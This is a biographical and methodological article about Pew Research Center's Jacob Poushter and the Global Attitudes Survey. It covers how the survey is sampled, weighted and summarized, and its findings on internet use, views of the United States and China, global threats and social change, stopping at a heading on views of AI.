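# Jacob Poushter: Career and Survey Research at Pew Research Center

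## Education, posts at Pew and how its global surveys are made

Jacob Poushter is a survey researcher at Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, DC. He is an associate director on the team that runs the Global Attitudes Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions each year. His earlier work with the team covered topics including phone use, the image of the United States and the threats people fear most. In 2025 the team asked people in 25 countries how they felt about artificial intelligence (AI). Poushter's job is to produce answers that can be compared between countries, such as whether Kenyans worry about AI more than Swedes do, which requires asking the same question in both countries and collecting the answers in comparable ways.

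According to his Pew Research Center staff biography, Poushter holds a bachelor's degree in history from Williams College in Massachusetts and a master's degree in international affairs from American University in Washington. The credits of Pew's international reports also list specialist survey methodologists, so he does not do the statistical work alone.

### Posts at Pew

Neither the biography nor the dated reports give the year he joined, but he was there by July 2009. Pew Research Center's *Confidence in Obama Lifts U.S. Image Around the World* (2009), published that month, is the earliest of those reports to name him, and it lists him as a research assistant. The contact list in Pew Research Center's *Global Public Opinion in the Bush Years (2001-2008)* (2008), published the previous December, includes four of his later colleagues but not him. This is only weak evidence that he started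 in the first half of 2009, because Pew might well have left an assistant off a contact list.

He was a research analyst by June 2010, when Pew Research Center's *Obama More Popular Abroad Than at Home* (2010) came out. He still had that title in July 2011, in Pew Research Center's *China Seen Overtaking U.S. as Global Superpower* (2011), and in June 2012, in Pew Research Center's *Global Opinion of Obama Slips, International Policies Faulted* (2012). By June 2016 he was a senior researcher, according to Poushter (2016), in *Acknowledgements*, the credits page of a report from that month, and he was still one in December 2017, according to Poushter (2017), in *Acknowledgments*. (Pew's website puts an author's current title at the head of old pages, so the 2016 page has "Associate Director" at the top and "Senior Researcher" in the text. The text is the one to trust.)

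Poushter became associate director after that and no later than August 2020, when Pew Research Center (2020) used the title in the credits of a report on the global response to Covid-19. The 2026 version of Pew Research Center's *Our Leadership & Staff* still lists him with that title. Richard Wike, who is on the 2008 contact list, directs the team, and Laura Silver has the same rank as Poushter.

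The credits also help separate his own writing from the team's. In a September 2020 report on global threats, Pew Research Center (2020) listed Poushter and the analyst Christine Huang first, ahead of Wike and more than a dozen other colleagues. Lead authors come first in such lists regardless of rank. A count of his publications is less reliable. The byline record behind Pew Research Center's *Jacob Poushter* page has 272 items under his name, but Pew's website also lists him as the author of single pages within a report, including the two credits pages, so he has probably written far fewer than 272 separate studies.

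Pew describes the job as designing questionnaires, managing survey projects, analysing data and developing topics for the annual survey. A different, perhaps older, version of the biography is on Aspen Institute Romania's *Jacob Poushter* page, which lists him as a speaker. It mentions writing for Fact Tank, Pew's former blog, instead of developing survey topics. He also regularly explains results in public, and has appeared on Bloomberg TV and the Canadian network CTV and sat on panels in Washington. He has travelled to present Pew's findings in Sweden, Portugal and Kazakhstan, according to the Aspen version, and in "Canada, Europe and Asia", according to Pew's.

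### What Pew's neutrality covers

Pew Research Center is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts. In a job advertisement, it calls itself a "fact tank" and says it "does not take policy positions". The Center's *Global Economic Gloom* (2008) was already labelled "nonpartisan, nonadvocacy".

Under this rule, if Poushter tells a journalist that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, he is reporting a survey result, not hinting that governments should regulate AI. Readers also cannot infer his own opinion from the fact that he never offers one.

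Researchers who stay neutral on policy still have to use judgment in choosing which subjects to ask about, how to word the questions and which number to put in the headline, and Pew says Poushter makes some of those decisions. Explaining the results also takes judgment. In the 2011 report, favourable views of the United States in Japan had risen from 66% to 85% in a year, and Pew Research Center attributed this partly to American help after the earthquake and tsunami that March. The survey also found that 57% of Japanese thought the United States had done a great deal to help. The team inferred from these two findings that the help contributed to the rise, which is sensible but less certain than the percentages.

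### Making the Global Attitudes Survey

A global survey begins with the wording of its questions. Translators have to put each question into the languages of the countries surveyed, and a phrase such as "more concerned than excited" must be equally strong in all of them. Otherwise, differences in translation will look like differences in opinion. Sometimes the same wording does not work in every country. In 2009, interviewers in most of the countries that got the question asked people whether they thought of the United States as a partner, an enemy or neither. In China, Pew Research Center noted, the choices were partner, competitor or both. The Chinese answers therefore cannot be ranked with the rest.

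Political outlook is also hard to compare across countries. In the 2025 survey behind Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, people in 19 countries placed themselves on a scale from "Extreme left" to "Extreme right". The scale ran from progressive to conservative in Japan and South Korea, and from liberal to conservative in the United States. Pew did not ask the question in India, Indonesia or Kenya. Any statement about how the left and the right see AI therefore treats these scales as equivalent and leaves out three large countries.

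Pew hires other firms to conduct its interviews. In 2025, Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre directed the international fieldwork, and the American firm SSRS handled the United States. Langer works through local partners, according to the privacy notice in Pew Research Center's *Pew Global Attitudes Project*. Interviews take place by telephone, face to face or online, depending on the country. Telephone interviews are cheaper and work well where nearly everybody has a phone, while home visits reach people without one.

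Pew aims for a nationally representative sample in each country, meaning a group of respondents whose answers can stand for those of all the country's adults, but it has not always achieved this. In 2010 the samples in China, India and Pakistan were disproportionately urban, according to Pew Research Center's *2010 Spring Survey Topline Results* (2010). (A topline is the document with each question's exact wording and the share choosing each answer.) City dwellers tend to be richer and better educated than villagers, so findings about "Indians" in the older reports often reflect the views of urban Indians more closely than those of the whole country.

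The dates of a survey also matter. Pew surveyed Israel both before and after Barack Obama's speech in Cairo on 4 June 2009. The share with a favourable view of the United States was 76% among the roughly 800 people who answered before the speech and 63% among the 400 who answered afterwards. The published figure for the year, 71%, combines both groups.

### The American panel, weights and margins of error

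US responses come from the American Trends Panel, a group of adults who take Pew's surveys regularly. Since 2018, Pew has recruited them by mail. It draws a random sample of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and sends each household a letter and a small payment. It invites the adult with the next birthday, so that the most eager member of the household doesn't volunteer instead.

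The AI report drew on two rounds of this panel. In late March 2025, 3,605 of the 4,045 members in the sample responded, and in June 5,023 of 5,737 did. Nearly all answered online, but 145 people in March and 181 in June took the survey by telephone. The response rates were 89% and 88% among people who had already joined the panel. The rate drops to 3% when Pew Research Center also counts everyone who turned down the original invitation or later dropped out.

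Weighting is meant to correct for differences between the respondents and the US population. Each member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of having joined the panel. Pew then adjusts the weights until the panel matches known figures for the population, and adjusts them again for those who completed the particular survey. Weighting also corrects for deliberate oversampling, such as the extra Jewish, Muslim and Asian adults included in the March round so that Pew could report on these groups separately. If a group makes up 2% of adults and 6% of respondents, each of its members counts as a third of a person in the national result. Finally, Pew trims the most extreme weights so that a few unusual respondents cannot have too much influence on the totals. Weighting cannot correct for differences that no benchmark measures. For example, people who join panels may be more trusting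 than others of the same age, education and religion, in which case their answers about AI could be off even after weighting.

The margin of error covers a narrower problem, the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*)

With 3,605 people, that comes to 1.6 percentage points. Pew's published margin for March is 1.9 because unequal weights make a sample less precise, in this case about as precise as an equally weighted sample of 2,700. The margin for June is 1.6. The margin for the difference between the two rounds combines both errors and is √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5 points. A smaller change between March and June could easily be noise. Pew also warns that question wording and practical difficulties in the field can cause errors that the margin doesn't cover.

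### Why a new method can disturb a trend

If Pew switched from telephone to online interviews in a country, the share of people who say they are "very worried" about something could move by several points without anybody having changed their mind. On the telephone, a stranger reads out the choices, and people tend to favour the last one they heard. They may also soften an opinion that they think sounds rude or ignorant. Online, they read the choices alone and lean towards the first. An interviewer can record "don't know" when someone volunteers it, but a web form may not offer that option. The two methods also reach somewhat different people.

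A change in the sample can do the same. In Pew's 2009 report, 76% of Indians had a favourable view of the United States, and the table gave figures going back to 2002. In the 2011 report the figure is 41%, and every earlier year is blank. The 2009 sample was disproportionately urban, while the 2011 sample was national. Side by side, the two figures would have looked like a 35-point fall in two years. Brazil's figures from before 2010 also disappeared, and its 2009 sample had been mainly urban too. The most likely explanation is that Pew did not want to compare national samples with urban ones, but Pakistan does not fit, because its 2010 sample was disproportionately urban and its older figures stayed in the table.

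### Reading a median

Pew usually summarizes results from many countries with a median, the middle figure when the countries' percentages are ranked. The 2025 survey asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share answering "more concerned than excited" ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea. The median was 34%, the 13th of the 25 figures.

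Population does not affect the median. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Greece about 10 million, but each contributes one percentage to the list. If the two countries swapped percentages, the median would still be 34%. India would heavily influence an average weighted by population, since roughly two in five people in these 25 countries live there. So "a median of 34% across 25 countries" gives the percentage for the middle country, not the share of all people in those countries, or in the world, who are more concerned than excited.

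A median can also hide a split between publics. In 2011, the median share with a favourable view of the United States across 23 publics was 60%, which was Ukraine's figure. The share was 20% or lower in five of them (Egypt, the Palestinian territories, Jordan, Pakistan and Turkey), and the unweighted average across all 23 was 53%. The 23 included Americans rating their own country, and without them the median is 58%.

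A median depends on which countries are included, so medians from different years are comparable only if they cover the same countries. Pew surveyed 24 countries in 2008 and 25 publics in 2009. To show how views of national economies had changed, it used only the 21 countries in both surveys. The median share calling their economy bad rose from 62% to 74%.

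## Surveys of internet, smartphone and social media use

In the 2010s, Poushter used the Global Attitudes Survey to measure how quickly the internet, smartphones and social media were spreading. He published the main results in two reports, in February 2016 and June 2018. All three technologies have spread much further since, so the figures no longer reflect current use.

### Forty countries in 2015

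Poushter was the sole author of *Smartphone Ownership and Internet Usage Continues to Climb in Emerging Economies* (2016), which drew on interviews with 45,435 people in 40 countries between March and May 2015. Interviewers asked, "Do you use the internet, at least occasionally?" They also asked whether people owned a cellphone and, if so, whether it was a smartphone, which they described as a phone that can access the internet and apps, such as an iPhone, a BlackBerry or a locally familiar model. Poushter counted people as internet users if they said they used the internet or owned a smartphone. Only these people were asked whether they used sites like Facebook and Twitter.

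In 2013, a median of 45% of adults across 21 emerging and developing countries were online by this definition. By 2015 the median had risen to 54%, compared with 87% across 11 advanced economies. Smartphone ownership grew faster, from 21% to 37% in the emerging and developing countries, compared with 68% in the advanced economies in 2015. Turkey changed most over those two years, with the share of adults online rising from 41% to 72% and smartphone ownership from 17% to 59%.

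Within each country, some groups were much more likely to be online than others. In Vietnam, 81% of adults under 35 were online, compared with 25% of older adults. In Lebanon, 92% of people with incomes at or above roughly the national median were online, compared with 41% of those below it. Men were more likely than women to be online in half of the countries, with the largest gap in Nigeria (48% to 29%).

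The education gaps are harder to compare because Poushter divided Chileans and Canadians at different levels of education. In Chile, 87% of people with at least a secondary education were online, compared with 26% of those with less. In Canada, 95% of people who had studied beyond secondary school were online, compared with 81% of everyone else. The higher cutoff makes sense in a country where most people finish school.

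A gap in percentage points also depends on how widely a technology has spread. The age gap in internet use was 8 points in both Ethiopia and South Korea. In Ethiopia, 12% of younger adults and 4% of older ones were online, making younger adults three times as likely to be online. In South Korea, the figures were 100% and 92%. Gaps tend to be small when almost nobody has a technology, grow as younger people adopt it and shrink once older people catch up. In *Smartphone Ownership Is Growing Rapidly Around the World, but Not Always Equally*, Taylor and Silver (2019) found that between 2015 and 2018 the gap in smartphone ownership between adults under 35 and those over 49 grew from 23 to 47 points in the Philippines and fell from 52 to 34 in Germany.

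### The 2018 report and social media

*Social Media Use Continues to Rise in Developing Countries* (Poushter, Bishop and Chwe, 2018) covered 39 countries. It used Pew interviews with 40,448 people in 37 of them in early 2017, a US survey from January 2018 and Chinese figures from 2016. The main questions were nearly the same, though Android replaced BlackBerry as a standard example of a smartphone.

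| Median share of adults | Report | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Poushter | 45% (2013), 54% (2015) | 87% (2015) |
| Online | Poushter and colleagues | 42% (2013–14), 64% (2017) | 86% (2015–16), 87% (2017) |
| Own a smartphone | Poushter | 21% (2013), 37% (2015) | 68% (2015) |
| Own a smartphone | Poushter and colleagues | about 25% (2013–14), 42% (2017) | 72% (2015–16), 72% (2017) |
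| Use social media | Poushter and colleagues | about 40% (2015–16), 53% (2017) | 60% (2017) |

The rows for the two reports do not form one series, because the groups of countries changed. Poland and Russia counted as emerging economies in the first report and advanced ones in the second, and the richer group grew from 11 countries to 17. The changes within each row are safer to use, and they suggest that the figures were near their ceiling in the richer countries but still rising in the poorer ones.

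Gaps by age, education and income remained within countries. In the Philippines, 83% of adults aged 36 or under were online, compared with 28% of older adults. In Peru, 81% of people with at least a secondary education were online, compared with 29% of those with less. About six in ten Peruvians with higher incomes owned a smartphone, compared with 24% of those with lower incomes. Rich countries could also have wide gaps, as in Greece, where 99% of younger adults and 52% of older adults were online.

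Results on social media use depend heavily on whether they are given as a share of internet users or of all adults. The first report used internet users, and by that measure Indonesia (89%) was far ahead of Germany (50%) in 2015. But only 30% of Indonesians were online, so social media users made up 26% of all adults in Indonesia, compared with 42% in Germany. The second report mainly used all adults, which is better for describing a whole country.

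Even by that measure, some poorer countries were ahead of rich ones. In 2017, 75% of Jordanians used social media, compared with 69% of Americans and 40% of Germans. Poushter and colleagues pointed to age as a possible reason, since the median age was 23 in Jordan and 47 in Germany, and 74% of Germans under 37 used social media. Age can only be part of the explanation, because older Jordanians were just 8 points behind younger ones and so must have used social media more than older Germans did.

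The examples in the social media question also varied by country and year. In 2017, interviewers in Ghana named ten services, including WhatsApp, YouTube and Skype, while those in Japan named only Facebook and Twitter. The Ghanaian list had only three names in 2015, and the share of Ghanaian adults using social media rose from 20% that year to 32% in 2017. The longer list probably explains little of that increase. The share of adults online rose from 25% to 39%, while social media use among Ghanaian internet users rose only from 77% to 81%.

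### Online "almost constantly" in 2025

By 2025, Pew was also asking how much of the day people spent online. *Most adults across 24 countries are online* (2025) is a Pew "short read", a brief article on one set of findings. Janell Fetterolf, who is also credited in the 2018 report, is the only author listed in Pew's byline record for the article, so it is the team's work rather than Poushter's.

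Pew surveyed 26,504 people in 23 countries and 5,022 in the United States. Outside the United States, interviewers asked how often people used the internet, "whether on a computer, tablet or cellphone", with answers from "almost constantly" to not at all. The median was 28% for "almost constantly", 40% for "several times a day" and 9% for not using the internet. The share online almost constantly ranged from 13% in Nigeria to 56% in Japan. Japan was unusual in combining the highest share online almost constantly with a sizeable minority, 14%, who were never online. Internet use still varied greatly by age. In Turkey, 64% of adults under 35 were online almost constantly, compared with 12% of those aged 50 or over.

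The 2016 report has no earlier figure for "almost constantly", as its highest answer option was "several times a day". The shares of people who use the internet at all are roughly comparable. In Indonesia the share was 30% in 2017, and the answers in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) put it at 82% eight years later. In Kenya it rose from 39% to 67%. The questions differ, but wording alone could hardly account for increases this large.

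### National income and technology use

Both of Poushter's reports plotted technology use against gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for price differences. In the 2015 data, the correlation was 0.87 for being online and 0.84 for owning a smartphone. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the countries lay on a rising straight line, and 0 that there was no straight-line relationship. A straight line based on income would account for about three quarters (0.87 squared, or 0.76) of the variation between countries in the share of people online.

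The link between national wealth and internet use was weaker among the richest countries. South Korea's GDP per person was about $20,000 below that of the United States, yet a larger share of South Koreans were online. Poushter suggested that national wealth might stop affecting internet use above a certain level of development. The 2018 report was less cautious and called the global digital divide "largely an economic story". That fairly describes which countries were ahead, but the chart does not show that income was the cause.

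GDP per person can't explain why some people within a country are online and others are not, because it is a single figure for the whole country. Rich countries also tend to have more schooling, better networks and more reliable electricity. In principle, those differences alone could explain why more of their people are online, even if household income made no difference.

Researchers have to compare people within the same country to learn how household income relates to internet use. Poushter did this and found that in all 38 countries with large enough samples, people with higher incomes were more likely to be online. This does not isolate the effect of income, because people with higher incomes also tend to have more education, and he examined one characteristic at a time in the reports. Separating the effects would require a model comparing, for example, richer and poorer Peruvians of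 the same age and schooling.

Internet use also rose in countries whose economies were shrinking, which is another reason for caution. In Greece, the share of people who said they used the internet rose from 49% in 2012 to 64% in 2017, although the economy had shrunk by an average of 4.2% a year between 2010 and 2015. Italy's share rose from 38% in 2007 to 70% in 2015, in a decade when its economy also shrank slightly. Something other than growth must have brought these people online. Falling prices, better phones and having friends already online are all plausible explanations, but the surveys did not test them.

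The 2025 results are the clearest example of a pattern that appears within countries but not between them. In most countries, people with lower incomes were less likely to be online almost constantly. Between countries, Pew Research Center found no significant relationship between GDP per person and the share of people online almost constantly, which was 41% in Turkey and 43% in Argentina, but 24% in Germany and 26% in Sweden. National figures alone therefore can't show how income relates to internet use within a country, and the same caution applies to the link between national income and awareness of AI in Pew's 2025 survey.

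### Who counts as an internet user

The share of South Koreans who said they used the internet rose from 87% in 2017 to 93% in 2025. The 2018 report gave a higher figure for 2017, 96%, because Pew also counted people who said they didn't use the internet but owned a smartphone. This difference in definition almost certainly explains the apparent fall from 96% to 93%.

Someone who opens Facebook every day may think of it as something on their phone rather than as part of the internet. Quartz's *Millions of Facebook users have no idea they're using the internet* described small surveys in two countries in which about 10% of Facebook users didn't know they were using the internet. More than half of them said they never followed links out of Facebook, compared with a quarter or less of the users who knew they were online, so the two groups may also differ in what they see.

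Counting smartphone owners was Pew's first remedy, but it left a gap. Because interviewers put the social media question only to people who already counted as internet users, they missed anyone who used Facebook on a basic or borrowed phone and said no to the internet question. In 2018 Pew began asking everyone about social media, and Taylor and Silver used the answers to compare three definitions. (Poushter is in the acknowledgments of their report, not the byline.)

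| Share of adults online, 2018 | Say they use the internet | Or own a smartphone | Or use social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| United States | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| South Africa | 52% | 68% | 70% |
| Nigeria | 44% | 50% | 54% |
| Kenya | 41% | 50% | 53% |
| India | 22% | 26% | 27% |

In South Africa, the share of people counted as online varies by 18 points depending on the definition. Most of that difference comes from counting smartphone owners. The social media question adds only 2 points, less than in Nigeria and Kenya. In Kenya, 14% of social media users said they did not use the internet, but including them raised the share online by only 3 points because Pew had already counted those who owned smartphones.

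Taylor and Silver adopted the broadest definition, which made their 2018 figure less comparable with earlier ones. Across eight emerging economies, their median rose from 40% in 2015 to 60% in 2018. With the old definition, the 2018 median would have been 57% or 58%, so two or three points of the 20-point increase came from the change in definition, which they marked on their chart.

The broader definition may still have missed some internet users. In a May 2019 short read on 11 countries, Silver estimated that between 5% and 25% of the population used the internet without realising it. The highest share, 25%, was in Kenya. This is about twice the 12-point difference between the narrowest and broadest definitions for Kenya in the table, though the two studies may not have counted the same things. Pew Research Center noted in the article that the error matters for programmes meant to reach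 people who are offline, since some people counted as offline already use Facebook or WhatsApp.

Some people may not understand the question at all. In Ethiopia in 2015, 24% of respondents did not know whether they used the internet or refused to answer, and 19% of cellphone owners gave no clear answer about whether their phone was a smartphone. In most other countries, these shares were 2% or less. The 2025 wording partly addresses this by reminding people that going online on a phone counts, but it does not mention social media. The 33% of Kenyans who said they did not use the internet may therefore include some who use Facebook or WhatsApp.

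## Surveys of the US image, global threats and social values

In the early 2017 interviews behind Poushter's 2018 report on social media, people in 37 countries also gave their views of the United States and its new president, Donald Trump. In its biography of Poushter, Pew Research Center singles out his work on the image of the United States and perceptions of global threats. It also mentions his studies of cultural change, the American-German relationship, and the differences between elites and the American public.

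### A country and its president

*U.S. Image Suffers as Publics Around World Question Trump's Leadership* (2017) reported the results of those interviews, which took place between 16 February and 8 May. Poushter co-wrote it with Richard Wike, Bruce Stokes and Janell Fetterolf.

Pew asks about the United States and its president separately. People rate the country by choosing one of four answers, from very favourable to very unfavourable, and Pew adds the two favourable answers together. They also say how much confidence they have in the president to do the right thing regarding world affairs. In the last years of Barack Obama's presidency, the median was 64% on both questions. By 2017, confidence in the president had fallen to 22%, but favourable views of the country had fallen only to 49%.

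In some countries, confidence in the US president differed widely from opinion of the United States. In South Korea, confidence in the president fell from 88% under Obama to 17% under Trump, yet 75% still had a favourable view of the United States. In Mexico, 5% had confidence in Trump, the lowest share in the survey, but 30% had a favourable view of the United States. Israelis have consistently viewed the country favourably (81% in 2017), while their confidence in Obama ranged from 49% to 71% during his presidency.

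The most likely reason is that people judge the United States on much more than its foreign policy. In the same survey, a median of 58% had a favourable view of Americans as people, and about two-thirds liked American music, films and television. Many people also expected little change under a new president. A median of 41% thought their country's relations with the United States would stay about the same, while 32% expected them to get worse and 15% expected them to improve.

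Still, ratings of the United States and confidence in its president often move together. Wike and colleagues found that ratings of the country tended to fall more where confidence in the president had fallen most, and they concluded that low confidence in Trump had lowered those ratings. The comparison between countries doesn't prove this, because an unpopular policy could lower both, such as Trump's plan for a border wall, which 94% of Mexicans opposed.

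The timing is better evidence, because both measures rose in Europe when Obama replaced George W. Bush and fell when Trump replaced Obama. In Russia, confidence in the US president rose from 11% to 53% between 2015 and 2017, and favourable views of the United States rose from 15% to 41%. A general drift in opinion is unlikely to explain changes in both directions. But a new president also brings new policies, so the surveys cannot show how much of the change was a reaction to the president personally.

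### China's lead in 2026

Pew's July 2026 paper *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* reported that more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in most of the countries surveyed. It drew on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May. Schulman and Silver wrote it with Laura Clancy and William Miner, and Poushter appears only in the acknowledgments.

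China was ahead in 25 of the countries, according to a companion report by Pew Research Center. The United States was ahead in Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland, and neither was clearly ahead in the other five. Schulman and colleagues had figures for 20 of the countries for every year since 2023.

| Median across the same 20 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
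| Favourable view of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

Joe Biden was US president in the first two years and Trump in the last two. The United States went from leading China by 26 points in favourability to trailing it by 10, as favourable views of the United States fell by 22 points and those of China rose by 14. In Canada, by contrast, favourable views of China rose by more (30 points, from 14% to 44%) than those of the United States fell (24 points, from 57% to 33%).

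China's lead does not mean that most people like China. In Germany, 33% had a favourable view of China and 27% of the United States, so large majorities did not view either country favourably. People can also prefer China overall and still rate it lower on particular matters. Only 13% of Canadians said the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 34% who said this of the US government. (Trust in the two powers to regulate AI, which Pew asked about in 2025, is another such matter.)

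The gap between views of the United States and views of its president also persisted. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, used the same survey and found that favourable views of the United States had risen since 2025 only in Mexico, from 29% to 40%. Confidence in Trump had not risen in any country and was just 11% in Mexico, so he was probably not the reason for the improvement there.

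The wider decline is harder to explain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, 20 days after the first interviews. Wike and colleagues used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, and their results suggested that views of the United States became more negative in some countries as the war continued. But people interviewed late in a survey may differ from those interviewed early, and regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured.

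Laura Silver gave other reasons in a news story carried by the public broadcaster WRVO (2026). She said the Covid-19 pandemic had become a distant issue, which helped China, while Trump's demands to control Greenland, the American raid that captured Venezuela's leader and the handling of the war in Gaza had hurt the United States. These explanations are plausible, but the favourability question doesn't ask people for their reasons. In The New York Times' *Global opinion shifts towards favouring China over the US, poll finds*, the political scientist Chin-Hao Huang cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the survey about China's long-term popularity, but thought it could serve as a report card on the Trump administration. The 20-country medians partly support him, since the American decline was larger than the Chinese rise, but China's figure rose every year.

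### Rating global threats

Climate change ranked as the top global threat in 13 of the 26 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Climate Change Still Seen as the Top Global Threat* (February 2019). Pew surveyed 27,612 people between May and August 2018 (The Japan Times, 2019). The militant group Islamic State (ISIS) ranked first in eight countries. Cyberattacks ranked first in four: the United States, Japan, South Africa and the Netherlands, according to The Hill's *Climate change, ISIS, cyberattacks top list of global threats*.

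The share calling cyberattacks a major threat rose from 54% in 2017 to 61% in 2018. The share saying the same of climate change rose from 56% in 2013 to 63% in 2017 and 67% in 2018. The Hill described the 67% figure as a share of the roughly 27,000 respondents, but it is almost certainly a median across countries.

Concern about ISIS was falling. Security Magazine's *Climate Change Still Seen as Top Global Threat* reported that the share calling it a major threat dropped in a single year by 16 points in Israel, 13 in Spain and 12 in the United States. ISIS still ranked as the top threat in Indonesia and the Philippines, both of which had suffered frequent Islamist violence. In WTOP's *Climate Change, ISIS, Seen as Greatest Global Threats, Survey Finds* (2019), Poushter said that climate change and terrorism had been at or near the top throughout the five years Pew had asked these questions.

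In Pew's surveys of global threats, people rate each item on a list as a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat, and they can call every item major. Pew then identifies the item with the highest share of "major" answers in each country. If 80% of a country's adults called climate change a major threat and 79% said the same of ISIS, climate change would come first there, even though the two worries were almost equally common. News reports often say that people "named" climate change as the top threat, which wrongly suggests that each person picked one danger.

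The most recent of these reports is by Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *International Opinion on Global Threats*, whose other authors were Maria Smerkovich and Andrew Prozorovsky. It covers 28,333 people in 24 countries, interviewed between January and April 2025, and the March round of the American Trends Panel. The list had five items. According to Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats*, the median share calling each one a major threat was:

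| Threat | Median across 25 countries |
|---|---|
| False information online | 72% |
| Condition of the global economy | 70% |
| Terrorism | 69% |
| Climate change | 67% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 60% |

Climate change did not rank first in any country, although its median was 67%, the same as in the 2018 survey. The match is partly luck because the two surveys covered different countries, but it is a reason not to read the lower rank as a collapse in concern. Only 5 points separate the top four items, so small changes in opinion can reorder them.

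Pew Research Center reported that fewer people saw climate change as a major threat in 2025 than in other recent years, but that concern was generally higher than in 2013. From 2013 to 2025, the share who saw it as a major threat rose by 24 percentage points in France, 22 in Mexico and 11 in the United States. In nine advanced economies, the share calling infectious disease a major threat fell from 74% in 2020 to 61% in 2022 and 50% in 2025, as the pandemic receded.

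Pew's threat rankings cover only the dangers included in each survey. Cyberattacks ranked first in four countries in 2018, but Pew did not include them in 2025. It did not include AI either, so the 2025 results do not show whether people feared AI more than terrorism, and they are not evidence that the public was unconcerned about AI.

Pew could avoid this problem by letting people answer in their own words, as it did in 2026 with open-ended questions about each country's most important ally and greatest threat. But people tend to mention whatever is on their minds that week, and someone seriously worried about five dangers may name only one. Researchers also have to sort thousands of different answers into categories. A fixed list is better for tracking one worry over time, as long as the item stays on the list and its wording does not change. For example, the results for "ISIS" in 2018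 and "terrorism" in 2025 do not form a continuous series, even though the two items are related.

### Diversity, equality, religion and family

*A Changing World* (April 2019), by Poushter, Fetterolf and Tamir, reports interviewees' views on whether diversity, gender equality, the importance of religion and the strength of family ties had changed in their country over the previous 20 years. Poushter told KUER, a public radio station in Utah, that the survey's aim was to find out how people were responding to a changing world.

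The 2018 survey covered 30,133 people in 27 countries. Medians of around seven in ten thought their country had become more diverse and that gender equality had increased. About six in ten thought family ties had weakened. Views on religion were more divided, and a median of 37% said it had become less important while 27% said more important.

People strongly favoured greater gender equality but were less enthusiastic about diversity, according to a summary of the findings by Poushter, Fetterolf and Tamir. In 24 countries, roughly half or more thought family ties were weakening, and in each at least half thought this was bad. Indonesians and Filipinos thought family ties were getting stronger and approved, while Nigerians were divided. Majorities in every country surveyed favoured closer families, according to Pew's press release in the Mindanao Gold Star Daily.

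Views on religion varied more. Roberts reported in the Catholic weekly *The Tablet* that 51% of Americans favoured a more important role for religion, compared with a median of 44% in seven Asia-Pacific countries. Europeans were almost evenly split, with 32% in favour and 33% opposed. A large share of people in both Europe and Asia took neither side.

The survey measured what people believed had changed, which may differ from what did change. An 18-year-old in 2018 could not remember 1998, and an older person may compare the present with an idealised childhood. Six in ten people thought family ties had weakened, but this does not show that relatives visited or helped each other less. To measure a change in behaviour, researchers would have to ask about it in both years, as Pew did with internet use.

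### The same question in different countries

People in two countries may also interpret the same words differently. "Family ties" might suggest parents and children in Sweden but cousins and grandparents in Kenya. A person who says that gender equality has increased is comparing the present with their own country's past, so a high figure may reflect a low starting point. The same problem affects Pew's April 2025 report on free expression in 35 countries, because people may judge how free they are by what they are used to. Some groups of respondents may also be more likely than others to choose strong answers such as "very favourable".

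Studies that compare fewer groups are easier to check. Poushter's March 2019 study of American and German opinion needed matching wording in only two languages. Comparing American experts with the American public requires no translation, but researchers have no complete list of experts to sample from, so the result depends on whom they count as experts.

Pew's published response to the objection mostly describes its procedures. In the notes to the 2026 survey, Schulman and colleagues explain that Pew classifies education levels under a United Nations system, which makes "more educated" and "less educated" groups more comparable between countries. They also leave out older figures from less representative samples, advise caution where the interview method has changed, and publish some of the figures readers need to see why.

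In 2024, Pew surveyed Hungary and Poland both by telephone and face to face. In Hungary, 44% of people had a favourable view of China in the telephone survey and 35% in the face-to-face survey. In Poland the figures were 26% and 18%. The telephone surveys took place in February and the others in the spring, so opinion may have moved a little. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. Both gaps were larger than that and in the same direction, so the method of interviewing can apparently affect results as much as several years of political change.

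The share of people who give no answer can also distort a comparison. In India, favourable views of China fell from 26% in 2023 to 18% in 2024, and unfavourable views fell from 67% to 52%, because the share who did not answer rose from 8% to 30%. Among Indians who gave an opinion, the favourable share barely changed, from 28% to 26%. Schulman and colleagues put the 2023 figures in a separate table for this reason.

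Pew's procedures make the samples and categories more alike, but people in different countries may still understand "favourable" or "major threat" differently. One possible test would be to describe the same fictional family to people in every country and ask how close its members are. If Swedes and Kenyans gave very different ratings, their answers about their own families would not be directly comparable.

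The objection weakens comparisons between countries more than comparisons within one country. Canadians rate China and the United States on the same scale in the same languages, so a strong or weak translation of "favourable" affects both ratings. The finding that China leads in 25 countries is therefore fairly secure. The same reasoning applies when Pew compares Canadians in 2023 with Canadians in 2026. The size of the gap between Pakistanis' and Canadians' views of China (90% and 44% favourable) is less certain, though translation alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. *A Changing World* is more vulnerable to the objection because its main comparisons are between countries and it relies on people's memories to measure change.

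## Surveys of public views on AI, 2025 and 2026

Pew left AI off its 2025 list of global threats but asked about it separately in the same survey. Poushter, Moira Fagan and Manolo Corichi published the results in October 2025 in *How People Around the World View AI*. Poushter is the report's first author and listed contact, so it is the part of Pew's international work on AI that is most clearly his.

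### Awareness and concern in 25 countries

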